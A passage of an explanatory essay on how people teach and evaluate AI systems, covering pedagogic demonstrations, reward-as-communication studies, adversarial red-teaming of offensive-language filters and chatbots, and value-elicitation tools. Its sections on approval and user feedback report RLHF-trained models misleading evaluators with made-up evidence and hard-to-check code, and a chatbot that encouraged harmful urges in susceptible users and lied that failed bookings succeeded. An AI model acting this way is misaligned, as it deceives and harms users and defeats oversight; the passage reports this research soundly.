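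Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which recovered the true reward function better from the paths meant to teach. The algorithm was not designed to account for teaching, so the gain came entirely from better demonstrations. However, extra steps on safe tiles did not lower the score, and the two groups scored about the same. The woman would give up more to teach her assistant this way, for instance by turning down a vacancy she wanted to look at.

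### Rewards and punishments as messages

People also use praise and punishment to convey information. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Participants could give feedback ranging from a mild shock to a few treats.

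A dog being trained to go into a house could learn from treats in two ways. It could take each treat as a message that its last step was right, and work out the route from many such messages. Or it could try to collect as many treats as possible over time. These lead to different behaviour if the trainer rewards every step towards the house. A dog that tries to collect treats can then step back, step forward again for another treat, and never go in.

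Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained a loop of this kind with a net positive reward. One possible loop was a six-step circuit that strayed onto the flowerbeds for two steps. It earned a dog 1.2 points on average, with each response scored from −1 to 1.

The trainers might have changed their approach if they had seen a dog going round in circles, so a later experiment let 180 people each train one of six learning programs over ten rounds. Two programs treated feedback as messages, and four treated it as a reward to maximise. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as messages learned to finish the walk. In simulations, the other four could learn this too if the trainer gave a large reward for entering the house by the path and punished wrong moves, but the real trainers kept rewarding the steps along the way.

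An assistant trained to maximise approval could have the same problem. If the woman gives a thumbs-up each time a conversation brings her closer to a decision, the assistant would get more thumbs-ups by repeatedly bringing her close to a decision than by letting her make it.

### Choosing the best examples

Machine teaching is the study of how to lead a particular learner to a particular answer with the fewest examples. Suppose a program estimates the average and standard deviation of people's heights from a sample, and a teacher wants it to learn values of 170 cm and 10 cm. She needs only two heights, 162.9 cm and 177.1 cm. A random sample would have to be very large to do as well. But she has to know which formula the program uses for the standard deviation. The usual one divides by one less than the number of examples. If the program divides by the number of examples instead, it will learn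 a standard deviation of about 7 cm from the same two heights.

To teach a reward function, the teacher needs demonstrations that together rule out every wrong answer. Suppose that in the tile game orange and purple are safe and cyan is not, which leaves seven wrong combinations. If the learner assumes that people avoid dangerous tiles and make no needless detours, a walk across orange rules out four of them, and a walk across both orange and purple rules out six. The remaining wrong answer is that all three colours are safe, and a visible detour around cyan rules that out, so two demonstrations are enough. A simple way to choose demonstrations is to pick, at each step, the one that rules out the most remaining wrong answers. This is quick, but it does not always find the smallest possible set.

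When the reward function has continuous weights, each choice limits the values they can have. Suppose the woman would accept two more hours of travel a day only for a pay rise of at least £11,000. If she refuses a rise of £10,000 and accepts one of £12,000, the assistant can narrow her threshold to a £2,000 range. Also refusing £3,000 would add no information. The most useful demonstrations are close to her threshold, so she can pick them only if she already knows where it is.

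Most people don't know how a learning algorithm works, so good intuitions about teaching other people may not help them teach one. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, proposed using teaching algorithms to improve how people teach. In the tile game, such guidance might be to cross every safe colour once and detour around each dangerous one, instead of looping. This approach works only when the teacher knows the answer and needs help conveying it.

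### When the learner wrongly assumes it is being taught

A learner could get more out of good teaching by expecting it. The pragmatic robots described earlier do this, and *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) reports that examples chosen for teaching help most when learners know that someone chose them to teach. The danger is that a learner may wrongly believe the examples were chosen this way.

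Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the danger of treating a person's behaviour as teaching when it may not be. In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person choose between the grass and an equally good pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching takes each route half the time, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which doesn't treat her choice as teaching, lowers the probability to one third. A pragmatic robot, which does, lowers it to zero. If she was only walking, the pragmatic robot has ruled out that grass is allowed, though she never meant to convey that.

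They also prove that one of the two possible mistakes is never worse than the other. In any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

| Human | Robot | Success in the earlier block game |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 100% |
| Teaching | Literal | 80% |
| Not teaching | Literal | 80% |
| Not teaching | Pragmatic | 60% |

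The proof has three steps. A pragmatic robot gives the best reply to a teacher, so it does at least as well with one as a literal robot would. A teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as someone who isn't teaching, because she is trying to help that robot. And a literal robot gives the best reply to someone who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic robot would. Mistaking a teacher for someone who isn't teaching is therefore safer than the reverse, as it was in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game.

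Under the proof, the pragmatic robot still does better when people are teaching. Milli and Dragan tested this on the paths that people had taken in the coloured-tile experiment. Even for people who were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the reward function correctly slightly more often than the pragmatic one, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The pragmatic robot had done better in simulations, where the human followed the model exactly.

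Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model was a better description than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people who were asked to teach. When the simulated teachers followed the teaching model only 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal robot at 90 per cent accuracy, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

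Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, three observations come from people with goal A and six from people with goal B. One ambiguous action accounts for a third of each group's behaviour. A model with these exact frequencies gives the two goals equal probability after that action. A model that wrongly doubles the action's frequency under B predicts behaviour less well, but it gives B a two-thirds probability, which is B's actual share of the cases. The second model infers goals better because the robot wrongly starts by giving the goals equal probability, and the two errors cancel. A robot with the exact frequencies and the right starting probabilities would do just as well.

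Literal robots did well with the tiles because a person who loops over safe tiles is still behaving sensibly for someone who only wants to reach the goal, so the literal reading stays roughly correct. The programs that took praise at face value failed with the dogs' path because treating praise as something to collect leads a program away from what nearly every trainer wants. The proof doesn't cover the praise case, since it requires teaching to help a literal learner at least a little. Designers therefore need to find out how people use a particular kind of feedback before deciding how to interpret it.

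### Training people to fit the algorithm

Developers could teach people to give answers that fit the algorithm's assumptions, instead of changing the algorithm to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the driving game described earlier, in which a move loses one point, a coin earns one and the goal earns 50. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects none.

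- Counting the points in each clip, A scores −1 and B scores −3. By the formula for comparisons given earlier, 88 per cent of people should choose A.
- Counting departures from the best possible play, the vehicle could have finished with 40 points from the start. After A it can finish with 36, so A wastes four points and B wastes none. By the same formula, 98 per cent should choose B.

If people choose B because they judge by the best possible play, but the algorithm treats their choice as based on counting points, it will infer that coins are bad.

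The simplest of the three interventions only reworded the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" when the intended rule was points, and with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" when it was best play. They measured whether answers moved closer to the intended rule, and whether an algorithm then learned a reward function that led to better driving.

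| Intervention | Intended rule | People (with / without it) | Answers closer to the rule? | Better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Best play | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Train people | Best play | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then change the game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
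| Train people, then change the game | Best play | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Points | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Best play | 9 / 9 | Not clearly | Yes |

The evidence that people's answers changed is good, especially for the displayed quantities, where the groups were largest. The evidence about reward functions is weaker, because it comes from comparing curves and the paper reports no statistical test. The two outcomes don't always improve together. Training people to count points brought their answers closer to that rule but led to poorer learning. Training for best play in the new game improved learning without a measurable change in conformity. Rewording also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random tunnels, where one question meant to promote a third rule significantly shifted answers towards best play instead.

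Defenders of this approach can compare it to explaining a survey question before people answer it. Most of the interventions helped the algorithm recover the points, so in the game they mostly clarified what people had to say. But the researchers had taught everyone the points in advance, and the woman has no such points to go by. If the assistant asks her which answer has "better immediate outcomes", she may report the same values in a different form, or she may start to give the salary more weight. Slovic's reversals suggest that such wording can affect the preference itself.

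Which rule people are taught also matters. Without any intervention, people's answers matched the best-play rule more closely than trained people's answers matched the points rule in the new game. Developers may still prefer the points rule because algorithms that use it are simpler, but they would then be training people out of a natural way of judging to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer and combining them. Together, the answers give a learner more information than either kind does alone. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it under the points rule, but buying the ticket was a mistake under the best-play rule.

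### Teaching an AI system to be fair

In the experiments so far, researchers told people what to teach. When people believe they are training an AI system but have not been told what to teach it, their behaviour changes in a different way.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game to study whether people act differently when their choices will train an AI system. In the game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, even though they would earn more by accepting. The researchers analysed data from 213 people, who each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. About half were told beforehand that their answers would train an AI system that they would encounter in a later session. This group rejected low offers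 ($3 or less) more often than the other participants did, but treated higher offers in the same way.

In a second experiment, people also did this when only others would meet the system, which suggests that they did not only want a fairer opponent for themselves. The cost was small in both experiments. The bonus was 5 per cent of the result of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. The result shows that people will change their behaviour to train an AI system, but not that they would give up much to do so.

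*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same pattern. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also invited people to play again and told them that this time their answers would not train anything. People who had trained the AI system before kept behaving as they had during training.

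This complicates a test suggested at the start, that a person who was only teaching should return to her earlier choices once she believes nobody is learning from them. The participants did not, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Participants might also have wanted to stay consistent, or have come to find low offers less acceptable. A habit would probably fade or stay tied to the game, while a change in how much they cared about fairness should also show in other situations. In either case, adjusting her answers for the machine can change how a person later behaves.

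People may not have been teaching in a very calculated way. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, some participants trained an AI system that would respond to proposals in a later session, in some cases their own. Accepting a low offer would benefit someone who expected to make offers to that system, both immediately and later, because it would teach the system to accept low offers. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Across the three experiments, Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied more on intuition than on deliberate reasoning. Kool had earlier told WashU that the training task might simply bring out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

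Whether such data are worse depends on their use. They will mislead a system meant to predict how people normally respond to offers. But if the system is meant to make offers itself, how people want it to behave may be what it should learn. Similarly, if the woman overstates how much her partner matters because she thinks the assistant needs correcting, the assistant gets a poor estimate of her present priorities but perhaps a useful instruction about how to advise her.

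### Which question to ask

A learner that asks questions does not have to wait for someone to provide the right example. The standard way to pick a question is to estimate how much the answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. It is one bit when both possibilities are equally likely, and zero when the learner is certain.

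Suppose the assistant gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that the woman puts her career first and that she puts her partner first. It could ask whether she would take the job if her partner refused to move. If she would answer yes with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, either answer will leave the assistant 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the question yields 0.53 bits. If it asks instead whether she enjoys her present work, the probabilities of a yes might be 0.6 and 0.4, and the question would yield only 0.03 bits. The assistant would need at least 19 independent questions of this weaker kind to learn as much as it would from the first.

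An informative question is not always worth asking, because the answer may not affect what the assistant does. Suppose it is about to draft a letter to the employer, and the right letter is worth ten points to her and the wrong one nothing. Without asking, it can expect five points. The strong question raises this to nine and the weak one to six. Now suppose it could also draft both letters, which would be worth seven points for certain. The weak question would then be worthless, because the assistant would draft both whatever she answered. The strong question would still add two points, so the assistant should ask it unless the effort of answering outweighs that gain for her. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the 2026 paper on clarifying questions mentioned earlier, applies this kind of reasoning to AI assistants.

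Questions also help the teacher. In Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz's *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, a robot called Simon used gestures to ask about a demonstration. The paper argues that such questions show a teacher where the robot is uncertain, which can help her give more informative instruction. In Cakmak and Thomaz's *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, the teacher and the learner both choose examples, and an experiment with human teachers showed some promise. This is a useful but limited form of mutual adaptation, since each question changes what the teacher knows about the learner but not necessarily what she wants.

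The calculation assumes that the learner knows how people answer. Suppose the woman has noticed the assistant's interest in money and wants to correct it. If she cares more about her partner, she still says no to the question about the job 90 per cent of the time. But if she cares more about her career, she now says no 60 per cent of the time instead of 10, because she doesn't want to encourage the assistant. The question then gives only 0.09 bits of information. If the assistant doesn't realise this, a no will make it 90 per cent sure that she puts her partner first, when it should be only 60 per cent sure.

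Like the assistance games, it assumes that she already has a preference to find. This assumption is least certain for the most informative questions, because they involve the sharpest trade-offs, which she may have thought about least.

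## Does opposition between learner and evaluator improve either?

People can help a learner by trying to make it fail, as well as by teaching it or answering its questions. The woman with the job offer could ask a friend to look for situations in which her assistant would misjudge her, and the assistant could then train on them. Opposition can also arise without planning, since an assistant trained on her approval can get it by fooling her. Planned opposition has improved learners in several experiments. Unplanned opposition can leave evaluators worse at spotting errors, though researchers dispute how often ordinary training produces it.

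### Adversarial teaching

In adversarial teaching, a person or program looks for cases where the learner fails, the learner trains on those cases, and the search starts again against the improved learner.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, tried this with a simulated robot arm. A robot that practises alone counts every lift as a success, so it may settle on a grip that a slight knock would break. In the experiment, whenever the arm picked up an object, a person could pull the object in one of six directions. The robot scored 1 if it kept hold, 0 if it never got a grip, and 1 − α if the person pulled the object away, so a larger α meant a larger penalty for a weak grip.

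The 25 participants each spent about ten minutes on one of five objects. The experimenters told them to make the robot fail, but didn't tell them that it was learning from them. For comparison, one robot practised alone and another practised against a program that was also learning and was rewarded for snatching the object. In the final test, each robot made 50 attempts at an object, with a random pull after each grasp.

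| Object | Still held after practising alone | After practising against a program | After practising against people (average of five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4% | 38% | 40% |
| T-shape | 34% | 54% | 47% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Round nut | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| Stick | 18% | 54% | 67% |
| All five | 26% | 47% | 47% |

Opposition helped most with the bottle and the stick, which a robot can easily lift with a poor grip. It made little difference with the half-nut, because the robot that practised alone happened to find a firm grip too.

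Duan and colleagues had expected people to be better opponents than the program, since people can see that a stick slips out most easily along its length. This knowledge helped with the stick but mattered less with the bottle, because almost any pull dislodged a badly held one. Some people also made poor opponents. One participant noticed that certain pulls were hard for the robot to resist and stopped using them, apparently to help it. Another adapted as intended, switching to rightward pulls once the robot could resist outward ones.

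### Attacks in words

The same loop works with language, where what counts as a failure is partly a matter of opinion. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a program they had trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to classify messages as offensive or safe. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the program would label safe. An offensive message was one that would not be acceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Once they had 1,000 of these messages, the researchers retrained the program on them and asked workers to attack the new version. They collected three rounds of messages in all.

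Workers could score up to five points a round. They averaged 4.56 against the original program, 2.56 after one retraining and 1.6 after two. When trying to beat the program, they also swore less and relied more on negation and figures of speech. Swear words appeared in 18 per cent of the offensive messages written with no program to beat, 2.6 per cent of first-round attacks and 1.2 per cent of third-round attacks.

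Dinan and colleagues also trained a program on 3,000 of the ordinary offensive messages. This comparison separates the effect of opposition from that of extra data. On the attack messages, this program scored 42 out of 100 and the one trained on attacks scored 68. The score combines the share of offensive messages a program catches with the share of the messages it flags that are offensive.

Training on attacks lowered the program's score on the original Wikipedia comments from 83 to 78. It caught slightly more of the offensive comments, but the share of flagged comments that were actually offensive fell from 85 to 71 per cent. Its gains also did not fully carry over to a new kind of attack. When workers could reply within a conversation, their average rose to 2.89 points, even though the program had by then trained on all three rounds. One worker answered someone who loved to read with "reading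 the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive and mark each reply they thought was offensive. Three other people then checked the labels. The researchers trained a filter on more than 5,000 of these conversations and added it to a chatbot, which changed the subject whenever the filter flagged something.

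In a test on 180 other hostile conversations, the chatbot gave acceptable replies 55 per cent of the time without a filter. A filter trained on older data, including the attacks collected by Dinan and colleagues, raised this to 87.2 per cent, and adding the new conversations to the training data raised it to 94.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from having a filter at all, but the new conversations more than halved the remaining failures. People found the filtered chatbot about as engaging as the unfiltered one. But the system had learned only when to avoid a subject, which is much easier than learning how to answer considerately.

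The attackers seem to have improved too. The odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15 per cent with each successive message in a conversation, and by about 4 per cent with each task a worker had completed. Xu and colleagues conclude that people were learning the weak points of the bot they were talking to. Some of the rise within conversations may instead have come from the chatbots' habit of copying what people wrote, which could have made conversations nastier as they went on. The workers became better at causing failures, but this does not show that they became better judges of what is offensive.

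### Approval without correctness

When looking right is easier to learn than being right, training on approval rewards the learner for defeating the evaluator's checks.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on people. One language model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers trained both with RLHF, then showed 45 evaluators outputs from before and after the training without revealing which were which. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

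| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The last two columns include only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong cannot explain the difference.

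After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they made up was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, but their judgments got worse because the errors were harder to find.

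Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that ordinary RLHF would teach models to mislead people. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. In about 87 per cent of cases, the model answering the questions received too little of the passage to work out the answer, so training could teach it to be more persuasive but not more accurate.

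Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used a model of general preferences. They used a newer language model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but probably not all.

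They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators often don't have all of it. This is true of many users. The woman, for instance, doesn't see where her assistant got its figures for rents. But a developer could easily give a reward model the passage, so the original experiment is better evidence about evaluators who cannot check an answer than about RLHF in general.

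### Singling out susceptible users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and that deployed systems trained on feedback from their users have already done so. User feedback carries an extra risk because the model knows something about the person who will judge it. A model trained on paid evaluators' judgments usually knows nothing about each evaluator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share.

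Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one task, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Most preferred responsible advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their urges. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their urges, while still giving everyone else responsible advice. It did so even when the descriptions of these users did not call them gullible.

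Some made-up scores show why such a small group is enough. Suppose a responsible answer scores 0 with susceptible users and 1 with everyone else, and a harmful answer scores 1 with susceptible users and −1 with everyone else.

| How the chatbot answers | Average score when 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Responsibly to everyone | 0.98 |
| Harmfully to everyone | −0.96 |
| Harmfully only to susceptible users | 1.00 |

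Training favours the last policy as long as the chatbot can tell users apart. A developer who looked at average satisfaction would see it rise by only 0.02. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem either. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores on these tests were about the same as before training.

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better. In one task, the chatbot's attempts to book travel failed out of the user's sight, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Filtering the data stopped this lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

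Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance that susceptible ones would reward harmful answers. The experiments therefore show that training can find and exploit susceptible users, but not how common such people are. They covered exchanges of only one or two steps, because training over longer ones was unstable, so the slower kinds of influence that formal models predict need separate tests.

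### When someone can check the failure

Opposition is useful when someone can recognise the learner's failures without relying on the same judgement that determines its reward. With the robot, the object either stays in the gripper or falls. With programs, a full set of tests can catch errors that two easy tests miss. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

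The check can consist of people's opinions, as long as the learner's reward doesn't depend on persuading the people who do the checking. The correct answers in the question task were those that three to five readers had agreed on with no time limit. Offensiveness depends even more on opinion, but the workers who attacked the filters knew what they meant by their messages, and the filter gained nothing by changing their minds. The people who checked the labels for Xu and colleagues judged conversations they had not taken part in.

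This also limits what developers can achieve by training learner and evaluator against each other. In the experiments by Wen and Williams, the learner kept adapting while the reward model or simulated user stayed the same. Developers could instead retrain the evaluator on answers that had fooled it, as Dinan and colleagues did with their program, but someone has to notice those answers first. The filter in the booking task caught the lies and missed the discouragement, so retraining it on the lies would not have helped it catch the discouragement.

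### Hard cases about values

Listings can show that the assistant got a rent wrong, but values have no such outside check. Suppose the assistant recommends a job that would keep her away every other weekend, and she approves. Her friend objects that she would hate it. The assistant may have misjudged her, but she may also have overlooked the weekends, her friend may be wrong about her, or she may have no settled view.

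Adversarial searches are especially likely to find lapses of attention, because any case where someone's judgment slips counts as a success. The evaluators in Wen's experiment had three minutes and missed the errors, which doesn't show that they valued false answers. Similarly, if the woman approves of a job description that mentions the weekends only in its last line, her approval is poor evidence of how much she cares about her partner.

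She could test this by reconsidering the case with more time and with the weekends away clearly stated. If she now rejects the job, the case mostly showed a limit of her attention. If she would accept two weekends away a month but not three, it showed something about her priorities that everyday choices might never have revealed. If her answer changes with the wording even when nothing is hidden, she may be forming the preference while she answers, as in Slovic's experiments. Someone other than the assistant should choose which facts to point out, because an assistant trained on her approval could choose the ones that make her agree.

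Even then, her friend's objection is only evidence. Xu and colleagues allowed for disagreement by asking workers to guess what share of people would find a reply unsafe. A reply that one person in ten objects to is less clearly a failure than a dropped bottle. A friend who knows her well may see something she has missed, or may be judging the job by his own values.

Cases chosen for their difficulty also give a distorted picture of ordinary ones. The program that trained on disguised insults wrongly flagged more everyday comments. An assistant trained mainly on the woman's worst dilemmas might likewise treat a weekend with friends as a test of her loyalty to her partner, so it would also need to train on many of her easy choices.

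## Do reflective conversations with AI clarify values or move them?

The woman with the job offer may not know why she prefers one of her assistant's answers to another. If it asks her to explain, she may put into words a concern she has had for years. She may also adopt a reason the assistant suggested and later think of it as her own. Reflective tools are meant to help people express concerns they already have, and some developers use what people say in these conversations to build reward models. If people adopt the assistant's reasons, those models are partly learning the assistant's own suggestions.

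### A reward model made from a conversation

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a tool that works out what one person means by a word such as "respectful" and then judges new behaviour by that meaning. Unlike standard RLHF, it makes a separate reward model for each person. It works as follows:

1. The tool groups similar recordings of an agent's behaviour and shows the user a typical one from each group. She comments on whether it is respectful and why.
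2. A language model reads her comments and guesses which features she is judging by. It also lists features she has not mentioned but could consider. She explains why each one does or doesn't matter to her.
3. If this has changed her idea of respect, she goes back and revises her comments.
4. Once her idea is stable, the tool looks for the recording it is least sure about and asks her to judge that one too.

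The tool measures its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the system gives a recording a 90 per cent chance of being respectful to her and a 10 per cent chance of being disrespectful, its uncertainty score, U, is 0.2. A recording at 55 and 45 per cent has a U of 0.9, so the system would ask about that one first. The finished reward model is a language model that rereads the whole conversation and decides whether a new recording counts as respectful.

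Blair and colleagues ran two tests at the University of Waterloo, using GPT-3.5. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards three others, each with its own orchard. In the second, nine people decided whether a driverless car should swerve or stay on course when either choice could kill someone. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 cases, 20 of which the researchers held back to test the models. For comparison, they also tested a version that had people's explanations of examples but no reflective dialogue, and small neural networks trained only on labels.

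| Model | Respect (21 people) | Driverless car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing because people disagreed so much about respect. One participant looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. The dialogue worked despite this disagreement and needed only four examples from each person. People agreed more about the car, and the networks did better than the dialogue there, though they needed 30 labels from each person, while the dialogue needed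 six examples. With nine participants, the gain from reflection in the second test could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

### What better prediction proves

People labelled the 50 cases after talking to the tool, so the tool was predicting answers it may have helped to form. In interviews, several participants in the first test said they had rethought what respect meant after the tool suggested other features. Blair and colleagues see this rethinking as a benefit of reflection, but it also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret.

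Suppose a man first thinks that respect means keeping out of other people's orchards. The tool asks whether collecting rubbish matters too, and he decides that it does, which changes his verdict on 10 of the 50 cases. A model given this exchange could predict all 50 of his labels, while one given only his first definition would get 40 right. The reflective model would lead by 20 percentage points, even though the conversation changed his standard instead of clarifying it. If the researchers had scored both models against the labels he would have given before the conversation, the model given only his first definition would have led by the same margin.

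A tool that talked everyone into the same simple rule would score even better. That did not happen here, as participants still disagreed widely after their conversations. Only seven of the 21 people in the first test revised their comments, and only one of the nine in the second, where the measured gain was slightly larger. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps even when people's opinions are fixed.

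That may be true, but the reflective model also had more to read. When someone corrects a wrong guess about her reasons, she gives the model useful information whether or not she has learned anything about herself. The results are therefore fair evidence that this kind of dialogue helps a model predict what a person will say next, which is useful for an assistant that has to act on her present definition. They do not establish that this definition is better or closer to what she cared about all along.

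### Values cards and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) also use a chatbot to interview people, but they aim to combine many people's values into a guide for training a model. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second counts as a value.

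The study's 500 participants were representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked a contentious question that someone might ask an AI system. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what the system should pay attention to in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it, or when the participant had last made a choice in that spirit. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the participant attends to, which the participant could edit. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

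Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants read three and decided whether the character had become wiser, meaning that the new value either clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else that matters. For example, the woman with the job offer might at first value keeping her promise to settle down, and later value making sure that she and her partner choose their future together. If most participants thought this change made her wiser, the method would draw an arrow from the first value to the second. Together, these arrows make up the moral graph, which in this study had 85 values and 100 arrows.

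Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, some of A's support passes on to D. In the abortion case, this method moved a value called "informed autonomy" to the top as more people took part. That value was the most common one among participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. Counting direct votes instead would have moved it slightly down.

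About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that people left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. But people might also feel represented and clearer if a chatbot had talked them into a new value.

The interviews might also replace a person's position with a different value that she accepts. A person who believes abortion is wrong may accept a card about finding the girl a wise older person to talk to, and still think the card omits her main point. The method leaves out political positions by design, which makes agreement easier to reach.

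The stories raise a more serious problem, because GPT-4 was instructed to find what the two values have in common and explain what the second one clarifies. Each story therefore already presents the change as progress. Participants could disagree, but they never had to compare it with an equally well-written story in which the character moves from the second value to the first. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody knows by how much. Until someone tests this, the arrows may partly reflect which values GPT-4 tends to present as wiser.

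### Thinking partners that may not give advice

Other tools are designed to avoid such influence by asking questions and leaving the conclusions to the user. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, mention a "Socratic" language model from 2025 that questioned people about their reasoning as they labelled data, and Reflecti-Mate, a 2026 chatbot that adapts its questions to a user's personal decision. Their own experiment tested whether people's priorities stay the same when an AI system only helps them think.

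The 200 participants, all US adults, each gave advice on three dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. One is almost the same as the woman's. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. The third is about a 23-year-old who has signed a tenancy two hours away, although he pays half of his family's rent and provides most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability. After writing their advice on each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

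Nobody had AI help with the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, with 50 assigned to each model. The researchers instructed the models to act as a thinking partner, not to advocate any values, and to leave the recommendation to the participant. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed text, compiled from the three models' output, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

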